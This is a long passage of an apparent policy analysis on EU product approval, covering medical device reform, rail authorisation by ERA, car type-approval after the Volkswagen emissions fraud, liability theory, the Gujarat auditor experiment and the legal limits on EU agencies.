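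Under this proposal, the notified body in the 2025 ventilator case would not have had to consult a panel unless the Commission had first added ventilators to the list.

Certificates without an end date have parallels in aviation and medicines. An aircraft type certificate doesn't expire, and the new medicines law drops the routine five-year renewal. But in both sectors, a public authority monitors the product after approval and can demand changes. For devices, the notified body does much of that work, so the strength of the periodic reviews would matter more than the certificate's end date.

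Under the proposal, a notified body would need grounds for suspicion before carrying out an unannounced audit. The PIP case makes this change harder to defend, because PIP's staff hid the wrong gel only before announced visits, and its notified body, TÜV Rheinland, did not act on the grounds for suspicion it had. The proposal would also let notified bodies replace visits with remote audits, and hold routine audits every two years where there have been no safety issues.

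Manufacturers would also be able to count a wider range of data as clinical data and rely more easily on studies of an equivalent device. This could spare patients unnecessary trials of well-understood products, but heavy reliance on studies of equivalent devices was a weakness of the old directives.

The expert panels would lose some reviews but gain other work. They would advise on whether a product is a medical device and on its risk class. They would also decide which products qualify as "breakthrough" devices or as "orphan" devices, which serve small groups of patients. Qualifying products would get priority, and the notified body would assess their evidence as it came in. An older orphan device could stay on sale after the transition period if a panel confirmed its status, so the panel's finding would have direct legal consequences, unlike a CECP opinion.

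EMA would continue to run the panels' secretariat. Osborne Clarke's *EU drug agency to take broader coordinating role in devices and diagnostics* (2026) explains that the agency would also help national authorities coordinate their work on classification, clinical studies, emergency exemptions and safety monitoring. It would have access to the EU's device database and set up a support scheme for small manufacturers. The law firm sees a move towards the more centralised system for medicines. Coordination would become more centralised, but EMA would gain no power to approve or reject a device.

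The Commission estimates that the changes would save more than €3 billion a year. It did not prepare a formal impact assessment, arguing that there were no viable alternatives to the changes. That argument is weak for the consultation procedure, which had obvious alternatives, such as keeping the current scope or letting a panel call in exempt devices for review. The proposal would also change how the AI Act applies to medical devices (see section 9).

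### Parliament, the member states and the TÜV association

Parliament's health committee voted on the proposal on 3 December 2026. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's text, with some changes. Five days later, national health ministers adopted their own negotiating position (a "general approach"), according to *Συμβούλιο Υγείας ΕΕ* (2026) on the Cypriot news site SigmaLive. The Cypriot minister, Neophytos Charalambides, said he expected simpler procedures to help keep safety standards high and devices available.

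Parliament and the member states are therefore much closer to the Commission than Parliament was in 2013. The main public concern after the PIP scandal was unsafe implants, but it now also includes the cost of certification and the loss of useful devices.

Germany's testing companies object to both texts. After the committee's vote, the TÜV-Verband warned that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*, a statement on the ministers' position, welcomes some progress but repeats the warning about fewer checks and weaker safety requirements for AI. The association's members earn money from these checks, so its opposition is unsurprising, but the PIP case gives it a good argument, at least on unannounced audits.

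The association would reserve lighter checks and lower costs for manufacturers with a proven record of quality and safety. EASA already does something similar when it takes a design organisation's performance into account. But device manufacturers can change their notified body, so a body that judged its own customers' records could use lighter checks to attract business. A common EU standard for a good record would reduce that risk, particularly if a public authority applied it.

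## Trains and cars: public authorisation combined with product rules

A new train needs certificates from a notified body, as a pacemaker does, but a public authority must then authorise it. A new car model also needs a public authority's approval, based on tests by a separate organisation. For trains that cross borders, legislators moved the final decision from national authorities to an EU agency, mainly to save time and money. They left the approval of cars to national authorities, and Volkswagen deceived several of them for years.

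### How a train gets its authorisation

Most of the technical requirements for trains are in the technical specifications for interoperability (TSIs), which cover subjects such as noise, wheelchair access and signalling. The EU Agency for Railways (ERA) drafts them and the Commission adopts them as law. A manufacturer must therefore follow them unless an exemption applies, whereas it could choose a different technical route from the one in a harmonised standard.

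*Directive (EU) 2016/797 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) sets out the approval procedure. Suppose a manufacturer has designed an electric train to run between Vienna and Budapest. The manufacturer first lists the requirements the train must meet, which are the TSIs and any Austrian and Hungarian rules that still apply, such as those on older signalling.

A notified body then checks the design and production against the TSIs. A "designated body", often the same organisation, checks compliance with national rules, and an assessment body reviews the manufacturer's risk analysis. Based on these bodies' certificates and reports, the manufacturer signs one declaration of verification for the train and another for its on-board signalling. A boiler manufacturer could start selling at this stage, without public authorisation.

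The train manufacturer instead submits the whole file through ERA's website, the One-Stop Shop. ERA examines the evidence on the TSIs, and the Austrian and Hungarian safety authorities examine that on their own rules. They check that the file is complete, relevant and consistent. They don't normally repeat the tests, but they can ask for track trials if they have justified doubts. ERA has one month to say whether the file is complete and four more to decide. If a national authority objects and cannot reach agreement with ERA, the dispute can go to ERA's Board of Appeal.

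This authorisation covers the train type. For each further train of that type, the manufacturer declares that it matches the authorised type, and ERA authorises it after a much shorter check. The company that runs the train must also make sure it is compatible with the route.

An authority can revoke an authorisation if it finds that the train did not meet an essential requirement when it was authorised. Under the European Union directive, the holder has a month to ask for a review, which suspends the revocation for up to another month. National authorities can restrict a dangerous train's operation in the meantime.

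### One decision in place of several

Before 2019, national authorities made all these decisions. Under the previous directive, from 2008, a country could require its own authorisation for a train already approved in another country. A locomotive hauling freight from the Netherlands to Italy through Germany and Austria might therefore need four authorisations. According to ERA (2024), each authority had its own procedures, technical requirements and safety standards, which made approval slow and expensive.

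The Fourth Railway Package, a group of laws adopted in 2016, was mainly meant to end this duplication. No safety scandal prompted it. The directive's preamble mentions improving safety, but lists it after completing the single railway market and reducing the cost and length of authorisation. The European Commission (2013) had also presented the reform as a way to make railways more efficient and competitive. It also wanted to reduce the risk that national procedures would discriminate against new companies.

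The Commission expected the package to cut the cost and duration of authorisation by 20%, according to a guide by EIM (2020), an association of railway infrastructure managers. ERA began issuing authorisations in June 2019, although some countries did not switch to the new system until late 2020. Only ERA can now authorise trains that will run in more than one member state. For a train that will stay in one country, the applicant can choose between ERA and the national authority.

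The table shows the applications each received in the first five years, excluding preliminary requests. The figures come from the European Commission's *The progress made towards achieving interoperability of the Union rail system* (2025), and the last column is calculated from them.

| Type of application, June 2019 to June 2024 | ERA | National authorities | ERA's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
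| Authorisation of a type | 685 | 1,174 | 37% |
| Authorisation of vehicles that match an approved type | 6,942 | 4,383 | 61% |

ERA received more applications than the national authorities, but most were for the short check. National authorities received almost two-thirds of the applications for types, which take much more work. ERA reports that applicants are switching to it even for trains that will stay in one country. The Commission agrees that some are switching, but found that most still choose the national authority for these trains.

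### Faster decisions, slow preparation

ERA generally decides on time. Its *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2021* (2022) states that ERA met the legal deadline for every decision that year. Railway companies confirm that ERA's part of the procedure is predictable. Their association, CER, says in *Simplification of the European Vehicle Authorisation Process* (2026) that ERA consistently takes five months for a full application. For a vehicle that matches an approved type, the average time has fallen from five working days to three.

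The work before the application takes much longer. CER cites a survey in which companies needed one to four years to get authorisation for an existing train they had fitted with the European signalling system, including the time spent preparing documents for the three kinds of assessment body. CER adds that these bodies are often overloaded and sometimes turn work away, as notified bodies for medical devices have done. A faster decision by ERA would therefore remove only a small part of the delay.

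Some of the remaining paperwork has little to do with safety. In France, thousands of vehicles of 132 types needed the same change to their radios. The applicants sorted the types into 12 groups, so that a notified body had to make only 12 assessments. But the One-Stop Shop could not accept a joint application for several types, so the applicants still had to file 132 applications.

The reform has done more to reduce the number of national rules. According to the European Commission, ERA counted 13,459 rules relevant to authorisation in January 2016 and 796 in June 2024, though part of this 94% fall came from the United Kingdom's departure. Since 2023, ERA has been able to authorise some passenger coaches without consulting national authorities, if no national rules apply to them. Signalling remains difficult. Governments asked for exemptions from the TSIs 228 times between 2017 and 2023,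 compared with 102 between 2009 and 2015, and most of the recent requests concerned signalling.

In November 2025 the Commission published an evaluation of ERA. According to EU Reporter's summary, *Evaluation of the European Union Agency for Railways*, the evaluation found that authorisation could be complex and burdensome, which had limited the expected savings, and that ERA's resources had not kept up with its tasks. ERA (2025) announced the evaluation under a headline about its "strong performance" but agreed that it needed more resources. Both accounts fit the figures, because ERA can meet its deadlines even when applicants spend years preparing.

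CER wants companies with approved procedures to certify some changes to trains themselves, and points out that aviation has worked this way for decades. CER would also let a new vehicle of an approved type start running as soon as the company files its declaration. This would save about three days on average, though CER argues that companies have to plan for the legal maximum of a month. Letting companies certify changes could save far more, but the 737 MAX shows the risk of a company misjudging which changes are minor. UNIFE, the train manufacturers' association, also asks for greater trust in industry, although UNIFE (2026) warns that some of the Commission's planned amendments could conflict with the Fourth Railway Package.

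The Commission had planned to propose a new law on ERA by 2026. ALLRAIL, an association of independent passenger companies, reports in *57th meeting of the Network of Representative Bodies* (2026) that the transport commissioner, Apostolos Tzitzikostas, promised on 12 November 2026 to strengthen the agency within the next year.

The rail example supports having a single authority issue the authorisation when a product will be used in several countries, because separate authorities can duplicate work or contradict each other. Notified bodies still do the testing, and ERA audits them, so the example doesn't show that the authority must also test products. If notified bodies are short of staff, adding a public authority above them does not make approval much faster.

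### How a car gets its approval

Car manufacturers had a single approval for the whole EU long before train manufacturers did. A 1970 directive created the system, and European approval of the whole vehicle became compulsory for new car models in the 1990s. The manufacturer applies to one national authority, such as Germany's Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (KBA), and every other member state must accept the result.

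A technical service, a testing organisation designated by the authority, then tests sample vehicles or watches the manufacturer test them in its own laboratory. The tests cover features such as brakes, crash protection and exhaust emissions. If the results are satisfactory, the authority issues a type-approval certificate.

The manufacturer then gives each car a certificate of conformity, which states that it matches the approved type. To check that cars continue to match, the authority examines the factory's quality controls before approval and at intervals afterwards, a process called conformity of production. These checks would help to catch a fraud like PIP's, in which the product differed from the approved design, but not one in which every car leaves the factory with the same illegal software.

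A car manufacturer doesn't have to use the authority in its home country and could choose from more than twenty. Authorities charge fees for approvals, and the manufacturer also pays the technical service. A car authority is a public body, but it can lose business to a more lenient one, much as a notified body can. Applicants for domestic trains can also choose, but only between two authorities.

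### The Volkswagen fraud

On 18 September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of cheating in emissions tests. The company soon admitted that about 11 million diesel cars worldwide, including about 8.5 million in the EU, contained the software that did this. The software recognised a laboratory test from signs such as the car's speed and the position of the steering wheel. It kept nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, within the legal limit during a test. On the road it reduced the exhaust cleaning, and emissions rose to as much as 40 times the US limit.

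The European test was easy to recognise. It took place in a laboratory at 20 to 30 degrees, lasted about 20 minutes and followed a fixed pattern of speeds that every manufacturer knew in advance.

European law already banned "defeat devices", meaning software or equipment that weakens emission controls in normal driving. But a European Parliament inquiry found in 2017 that national authorities had not looked for them before the scandal. They had reason to be suspicious, because the Commission's research centre had reported in 2011 that diesel cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than in the laboratory.

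Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the problem by driving three diesel cars on American roads with portable measuring equipment on board. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, had commissioned the study. One of the two Volkswagens emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit. The researchers published their results in May 2014, and American regulators questioned Volkswagen for more than a year before it confessed.

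Authorities in Germany, Spain, Luxembourg and the United Kingdom had all approved cars from the Volkswagen group. Competition between authorities gave each of them a reason not to be stricter than the law required. But competition is probably not the main explanation for the fraud, because the EPA had no competitors and still certified the cars for about six years. An agency that relies on a predictable test can be deceived even if it does not have to attract customers.

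Competition and divided responsibility mattered more once Volkswagen's fraud was public. In the United States, the company agreed in 2016 to a settlement worth up to $14.7 billion, followed by $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. In Europe, only the authority that had approved a vehicle type could withdraw the approval. In December 2016 the Commission opened legal proceedings against four countries for failing to penalise Volkswagen.

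The KBA ordered a recall and approved new software for the affected cars. But the new software fully cleaned the exhaust only when the outside temperature was between 15 and 33 degrees Celsius. In July 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that this temperature limit was also a defeat device, and that it was illegal if it had to operate for most of the year in normal driving. A public authority had therefore approved the remedy as well as the original cars, even though by then it knew to look for defeat devices.

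### Testing by someone the manufacturer did not choose

The EU first changed the testing rules, requiring new car models from September 2017 to also pass an emissions test on public roads, where traffic, hills and weather vary. Software can still check for signs of such a test, but fewer of them are reliable.

Regulation 2018/858, which has applied since September 2020, then changed the supervision of cars and of the authorities that approve them:

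- The Commission can test cars that are already on sale or in use. If they break the rules, it can order a recall throughout the EU and fine the manufacturer up to €30,000 per car, unless a member state has already penalised it for the same offence.
- Each member state must test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 registered in the previous year. That would mean about 70 tests a year for a country with 2.8 million new registrations, roughly the number of new cars in Germany.
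- A member state can act against a dangerous or illegal car on its own territory without waiting for the authority that approved it.
- Authorities and technical services can demand access to a car's software and algorithms.
- The Commission assesses national approval authorities at least every five years, and the rules for designating technical services are stricter.

Manufacturers can still choose their approval authority and still pay for the tests before approval. Legislators gave the Commission and other member states the power to check a national authority's work after a car is on sale, rather than creating a European agency for cars. These checks mean manufacturers gain less by looking for a lenient authority.

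The Volkswagen case supports independent testing more strongly than it supports moving approval to another authority. The tester should be able to take a car from the road or a showroom and choose conditions the manufacturer cannot predict. Approval still matters, because someone must have the power to recall the cars if they fail the test. Before 2020 that power lay mainly with the authority that had approved the car, which would have had to admit its own mistake to order a recall.

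## Why legislators choose public approval, and what an EU agency may decide

Any account of why legislators choose public approval has to explain why medicines, aircraft, trains and cars need it but medical devices generally don't.

### Six explanations and five sectors

The table applies six common explanations to the five sectors. "Yes" means the explanation fits what legislators did. For devices, it fits only if it shows why legislators did not require public approval.

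| Explanation | Medicines | Aircraft | Devices | Trains | Cars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buyers cannot judge quality, even after use | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Harm is severe or irreversible | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| No adequate technical standards exist | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| The manufacturer pays the examiner | No | No | No | No | No |
| A disaster created political demand | Yes | No | No | No | No |
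| One decision replaces many national ones | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |

Buyers' ability to judge a product doesn't fully explain which products need public authorisation. Patients who recover after taking a medicine can't tell whether it cured them, because they might have recovered anyway. Gehring and Krapohl (2007), in *Supranational regulatory agencies between independence and control*, a study of EMA's early years, argue that strict rules therefore benefit producers as well as patients, since both need a working market. Women with PIP implants couldn't judge the gel inside the implants either, but legislators left the approval of implants to notified bodies. Trains need public authorisation even though railway companies employ engineers who can specify and test what they buy.

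Within a sector, the severity of possible harm helps explain how much outside checking a product gets. Small drones get less than passenger aircraft, and bandages get less than pacemakers. But severity doesn't explain who does the checking. A gas boiler can kill a family if it is faulty, yet notified bodies certify boilers, rather than a public agency.

A lack of standards explains why each medicine needs an expert judgement. It also helps to explain the expert panels for devices, because a notified body can skip the consultation if the manufacturer has followed common specifications. But trains have detailed, compulsory specifications and cars have fixed tests, and both still need public approval.

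The conflict of interest that arises when manufacturers pay their examiners does not explain the choice of public approval in any of the five cases. EMA and EASA get most of their funding from applicants' fees, and train manufacturers still pay notified bodies. Medicines had no system of private examiners to replace when governments introduced authorisation in 1965. In the 2013 debate on medical devices, the conflict of interest was a major argument, but legislators kept the private examiners.

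Thalidomide led directly to public approval of medicines. The PIP and Volkswagen scandals led to closer supervision of the existing procedures. Disasters seem to influence the timing of legislation more than the choice of procedure.

The wish for a single decision explains why the EU set up all three agencies. Gehring and Krapohl call the mutual recognition of medicines before EMA a complete failure. Device and car manufacturers had no such problem, since a single certificate or approval was already valid throughout the EU. But the wish for a single decision doesn't explain why medicines, aircraft and trains need public approval, since national authorities were already approving them before decisions moved to the EU.

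### Lobbying and inheritance

Lobbying is a rival explanation. Gehring and Krapohl agree with earlier researchers that the pharmaceutical industry, rather than public health groups, promoted the central route for medicines. In a 2001 survey for the Commission, more than 90% of the companies that had applied were satisfied with it. The device industry fought just as hard against an agency.

These positions are consistent if companies want as few approvals as possible. A central decision spared medicine companies many national procedures, whereas device manufacturers already needed only one certificate. The influence of lobbying is therefore hard to separate from the wish for a single decision. The device debate suggests that support from consumer groups and insurers isn't enough when the industry objects, but it is only one case.

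The other rival explanation is institutional inheritance, in which legislators build on the organisations they already have. This fits all five sectors, because national authorities had experts on medicines, aircraft, trains and cars, while much of the expertise on medical devices was in the notified bodies.

But inheritance doesn't explain why governments created the first authorities, or why they gave up public certificates for measuring instruments. The severity of the possible harm probably explains the difference, because a badly designed airliner can kill people, while an inaccurate petrol pump only costs drivers money.

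The most plausible account combines several of these explanations. Governments first introduced public approval for products that could do serious harm. The approval authorities then lasted because they had the experts, and the EU took over decisions when repeating them in every country became too costly. If so, severe risk alone would probably not lead the EU to replace private examiners with an agency.

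### When liability is not enough

Legislators could also let companies sell without approval and make them pay for any harm. Steven Shavell, an American economist, set out when this works in a paper that appeared in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984. The earlier working paper, Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four conditions that determine whether liability or regulation is better:

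- **Knowledge:** Liability has an advantage if companies know more than the authorities about the risks and how to reduce them.
- **Ability to pay:** Regulation has an advantage if a company could cause more harm than it can pay for.
- **Chance of a lawsuit:** Regulation has an advantage if victims are unlikely to sue, for example because they can't identify who harmed them.
- **Administrative cost:** Liability often costs less to run, because courts act only after harm occurs, while regulators have to check products that would never have hurt anyone.

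*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) gives the basic mathematics. Suppose a company spends *x* on care, *p(x)* is the resulting probability of an accident, and *h* is the harm it would do. A company that always pays for the harm will minimise *x + p(x)h*. Society wants to minimise the same total, so the company chooses the right amount of care without a regulator having to calculate it.

This result doesn't hold if the company can't pay the full damages. For example, a €2 million precaution might reduce the probability of a €1 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. It is worth taking because it prevents €5 million of expected harm. But a company with €100 million in assets can't lose more than that, so the precaution saves it only €0.5 million and it has no financial reason to take it. If victims sue only half the time, the saving falls to €0.25 million. Shavell notes that courts could award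 higher damages to make up for missing lawsuits, but this doesn't help if the company can't pay the ordinary damages.

PIP's bankruptcy illustrates the problem of companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause. Volkswagen illustrates the problem of harm that does not lead to lawsuits, since hardly anyone could prove that a particular car's exhaust had damaged their lungs. Airliners fit less well, because investigators examine crashes thoroughly, large manufacturers have substantial assets and insurance, and Boeing knew far more about the 737 MAX than the FAA did. Yet the threat of liability did not stop Boeing from misjudging the risk, whereas Shavell's basic result assumes that a company knows how much its precautions reduce the probability of an accident.

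A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), finds that using liability and regulation together is generally best. EU law does this for medicines, where a company remains liable after its product is authorised. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) adds that courts make mistakes, and that unpredictable lawsuits can discourage innovation and other useful activity. It argues that safety standards set in advance can reduce this risk, and that in some situations compliance should protect a company from liability altogether.

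Shavell's conditions are reasons for regulation in general, including safety standards that authorities enforce after sale. They don't settle whether anyone should examine a product before sale, or whether the examiner should be public or private.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Payment by the manufacturer may not explain legislators' choices, but it can still distort an examiner's findings. Some of the best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where many highly polluting factories must submit an annual environmental audit and hire and pay the private auditors who measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of another arrangement, carried out with the state's regulator.

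The existing system had safeguards. The regulator recertified auditors every two years and could remove those who filed false reports, and no audit firm could work for the same factory for more than three years in a row. But a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees, and factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, so auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

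The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for new rules in 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
- Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, called back-checks.
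- In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000.

Near the end, the researchers back-checked some of the factories under the old rules. Auditors had reported that only 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, an air pollutant, while the back-checks found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings were just under the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings falsely showed that a factory complied.

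The new rules made such false readings 80% less likely. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from using better auditors.

Factories under the new rules also reduced their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary), mostly because the worst polluters cut their emissions. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator mostly reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for extreme violations, so factories slightly over the limit had less to fear from an honest audit.

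Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and brought $7,300 in benefits. They warn that the results may not apply to other sectors and might weaken over time, for instance if the back-checkers began colluding with the auditors.

Notified bodies have a similar conflict of interest, but much of their work is harder to check. A second engineer can repeat a pollution reading, whereas two competent doctors may disagree about whether a trial is good enough. Back-checks would be most useful for factual tasks, such as comparing PIP's gel purchases with its production. The expert panels already review some clinical judgements, but they don't pick files at random, and a notified body's pay doesn't depend on what they find.

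Random assignment would also be difficult, because only some notified bodies can assess a given type of implant, and each needs time to understand a complex product. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning examiners for longer periods in such cases. The conflict of interest may also be weaker in Europe now. Notified bodies have been short of capacity, so they have less need to please customers than auditors who compete by selling cheap reports.

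The auditors in the experiment became more truthful while remaining private, so it supports changing how manufacturers and notified bodies are matched, and who pays, at least as much as it supports an agency. The researchers introduced the changes together, so they can't tell how well any one of them would work alone, although reporting improved further when the accuracy bonus began. The EU now has something like back-checks for cars already on sale, but manufacturers still choose and pay their examiners.

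### From *Meroni* to short selling

EU law limits the decisions that legislators can give an agency. The EU treaties assign powers to particular institutions, such as the Commission, and letting another body use those powers could upset the balance between the institutions.

The Court of Justice set the main limits in 1958 in *Meroni* (Case 9/56). The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two private-law bodies run a scheme that charged steel companies a levy to subsidise imported scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged a demand for payment, and the Court annulled the demand.

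In the passage reproduced by Patrin (2021), the Court allowed an institution to delegate clearly defined executive powers, which judges can review against objective criteria. It ruled out delegating a wide discretion that could amount to making economic policy, because this would cause "an actual transfer of responsibility". In *Romano* (1981), the Court added that agencies can't receive regulatory powers (Simoncini, 2025).

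The Court relaxed these limits in a case about short selling, in which traders sell shares they don't own and hope to buy them more cheaply later. A 2012 EU regulation let the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) restrict or ban the practice in an emergency. The United Kingdom asked the Court to annul this power. The Court's adviser, Niilo Jääskinen, also thought the Court should annul it, because he thought it went beyond harmonising national laws (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-270/12*, 2013).

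The Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the power in January 2014. Its *Judgment in Case C-270/12* (2014) lists the restrictions that persuaded the judges. ESMA could act only against a threat with cross-border implications, and only if national authorities had failed to deal with it. It also had to consult the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the financial system, and review each measure at least every three months. The Court concluded that the powers were "precisely delineated" and that judges could review them.

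The Court also held that the treaties now allow agencies to adopt measures of general application (quoted in Repasi, *Assessment of the Judgment of the European Court of Justice*, 2014). According to *A Judicial Re-Thinking on the Delegation of Powers to European Agencies* (2019), the judgment made *Meroni* more flexible and superseded *Romano*. But Scholten and van Rijsbergen point out in *Limits of Agencification in the European Union* that the treaty articles on delegated and implementing acts still don't mention agencies among the bodies that may adopt them.

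Two later cases about failing banks help show where the limit now lies. Both concerned the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that plans how to wind down or rescue large banks. In June 2024 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the Board's scheme to rescue Banco Popular, a Spanish bank, took legal effect only through the Commission's endorsement, so investors had to challenge the Commission's decision.

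In the second judgment, *ABLV Bank AS, en liquidation v Single Resolution Board* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the Board's decision not to rescue a Latvian bank. According to the Board, the Court confirmed that the Board can make such a decision without another institution's approval. A rescue does need the Commission's approval, perhaps because it involves choices about who bears the losses.

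### Why EMA advises and EASA decides

*Meroni* is a common explanation for EMA's advisory role. Gehring and Krapohl write that it prevented legislators from giving agencies extensive formal decision-making powers. Weighing a drug's survival benefit against liver damage requires wide discretion. By contrast, EASA usually compares a design with published specifications, and ERA checks a train's file against compulsory ones, so judges can more easily see whether these agencies followed the rules.

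This explanation is incomplete, because EASA also exercises discretion when it writes special conditions for a new technology or decides whether an unusual design is equally safe. Politics also mattered. When the Commission proposed removing the committee of member state representatives from medicines decisions, national governments refused and accepted only a weaker form of veto.

In practice, EMA has almost as much influence over its decisions as EASA has over its own. Gehring and Krapohl found that no Commission proposal up to May 2001 departed from EMA's opinion. The member states' committee never rejected a proposal, and 253 of 262 authorisation decisions went through in writing without a committee meeting. The average application ran to about 250,000 pages, and the Commission had no scientific staff of its own to check EMA's work.

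The courts also make it hard to overrule the science. In 2000 the Commission withdrew the authorisations of several old obesity medicines after EMA's committee had changed its mind about them. The companies sued and won, because the committee had reassessed the medicines without new scientific evidence. A company can easily challenge a refusal, but a patient usually can't challenge an approval, because the decision doesn't affect that patient individually.

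The Commission's formal role in medicines therefore seldom changes the result, but it leaves a political institution legally responsible for the decision.

### A new agency under Article 114

Legislators would probably base a new agency for product approval on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets them harmonise national laws to improve the internal market. EASA and ERA are imperfect precedents because they are based on the treaty's transport articles, but ESMA is based on Article 114. In 2006 the Court also accepted that article's predecessor as the basis for the EU's cybersecurity agency. The short-selling judgment confirmed that measures under Article 114 can let an agency make decisions that bind individual companies.

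The agency's work would have to support harmonised rules, for example by preventing each country from setting up its own approval procedure. Wanting safer products would not be enough to justify the agency, although Article 114 requires the Commission's proposals to aim for a high level of protection. Legislators would also need to define the agency's powers and make its decisions open to review.

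How much discretion an EU agency may have is still uncertain. ACER, the EU's energy agency, increasingly exercises broad technical discretion. Tovo (2026) argues in *Beyond Meroni* that this can be compatible with *Meroni* if the overall system of review is strict, including full review by ACER's Board of Appeal. EASA and ERA also have appeal boards. Member states still take the limits seriously. Roux (2026) reports in *Some of ESMA’s empowerments need further framing, legal service says* that the Council's lawyers wanted tighter limits on new powers the Commission had proposed for ESMA.

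Within such limits, agencies can have strong powers. ESMA and the new Anti-Money Laundering Authority can investigate companies and fine them heavily, according to a 2026 policy brief from the think tank Bruegel. The brief considers a similar agency to enforce the EU's digital laws, including the AI Act. The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, is part of the Commission, so its decisions don't involve delegating power to an agency.

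A public authority's judgement is most useful for new technologies that don't yet have adequate standards, but legislators also find it hardest to define an agency's powers precisely in these cases. The medicines procedure avoids much of this problem because the agency assesses the product and the Commission decides whether to authorise it. An agency that issues its own certificates, as EASA does, would be in a safer legal position once it had detailed specifications to apply.

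## What public approval gains and what it costs

Anyone who reviews products before sale can mistakenly approve a harmful product, or block or delay a good one. The victims of harmful products, such as the women with PIP implants, are easy to identify. Patients who die while waiting for a useful device are much harder to identify, because usually nobody knows that earlier approval would have helped.

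A reviewer who becomes stricter without asking for more evidence will approve fewer harmful products but reject more good ones. Better evidence can reduce both kinds of mistake, but it takes time and money to collect.

### A simple test

Review before sale is worth its cost if

*p · d · H > (1 − p) · f · B + D + C*

On the left, *p* is the probability that the product is harmful, *d* is the share of harmful products the reviewer detects, and *H* is the harm avoided by stopping one. On the right, *f* is the share of good products the reviewer wrongly rejects, *B* is the benefit lost each time, *D* is the loss from delay, and *C* is the cost of the review.

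Suppose a new heart implant has a 10% chance of being harmful. If it is harmful, it would do €500 million of damage; if not, it would bring €200 million of benefit. Either a notified body or a stricter, slower agency could review it. The numbers here and in the table are invented.

| | Notified body | Agency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful products detected (*d*) | 50% | 80% |
| Good products rejected (*f*) | 5% | 10% |
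| Expected harm avoided (*p · d · H*) | €25 million | €40 million |
| Expected benefit lost ((1 − *p*) *· f · B*) | €9 million | €18 million |
| Cost of delay (*D*) | €5 million | €15 million |
| Cost of review (*C*) | €1 million | €3 million |
| Net benefit | €10 million | €4 million |

Both reviews pass the test, but the notified body is the better choice because the agency prevents an extra €15 million of expected harm at an extra cost of €21 million. Supporters of an agency therefore need to compare it with the existing review rather than with no review.

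The agency becomes the better choice once the possible harm, *H*, exceeds €700 million. At €5 billion, its net benefit is €364 million, compared with €235 million for the notified body.

If nobody knows *p*, it helps to calculate how high it must be for the agency's benefits to exceed its costs. The threshold is about 14% with €500 million at stake, 1.5% with €5 billion, and about 0.14% with €50 billion.

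Uncertainty about *p* doesn't by itself justify the stricter review. If experts consider 2% and 18% equally likely, the average is still 10% and the notified body is still the better choice. But uncertainty does make information valuable. If a quick screening could distinguish the two cases, the agency could review only the 18% products and let the others through unreviewed. The average net benefit would then rise from €10 million to almost €19 million, minus the cost of screening. EASA's risk classes and the screening of device files apply the same idea.

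The test is least useful when *H* is very large and *p* is a guess. With €50 billion at stake, the agency does about €20 million worse than the notified body if *p* is one in 10,000, but €128 million better if it is one in 100. Experts on a new technology could easily disagree about *p* by that much. The agency is also worth its extra cost only if it is better at detecting the danger. If neither reviewer knows what to look for, the agency adds cost without preventing more harm, however large *H* is.

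The test leaves out products that companies never submit. It therefore misses any harm avoided when review deters dangerous products, and any benefits lost when companies hold back useful products because expected sales would not pay for the trials.

### Safety alerts for European and American devices

Medical devices allow a rare comparison of the two kinds of reviewer, because notified bodies in Europe and the FDA in the United States review many of the same products. In *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016) identified 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that received a CE mark between 2005 and 2010. They then searched for safety alerts and recalls up to January 2016.

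Of the 232 devices approved first in the EU, 62 (27%) had an alert or recall, compared with 11 of the 77 (14%) approved first in the United States. After adjustment for differences such as device type and company size, EU-first devices had 2.9 times the rate of alerts and recalls of US-first devices. The 95% confidence interval is 1.4 to 6.2, so the direction of the difference is much clearer than its size.

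The study doesn't prove that notified bodies caused the difference. Companies chose where to launch each device, and they may have taken their riskier designs to Europe first. The EU-first group also includes 103 devices that had no American approval. The FDA might have stopped some of these, but their manufacturers may never have applied. Alerts and recalls also vary in seriousness, and their number depends partly on how hard people look for problems.

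The American side of the comparison also includes procedures of varying strictness. TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts* reports that 40% of the devices approved in both places used the American 510(k) route, which generally requires only that a device be substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Another 21% went through a new premarket approval, the strictest route. The typical gap between European and American approval was one month for 510(k) devices and 36 months for those needing a new premarket approval.

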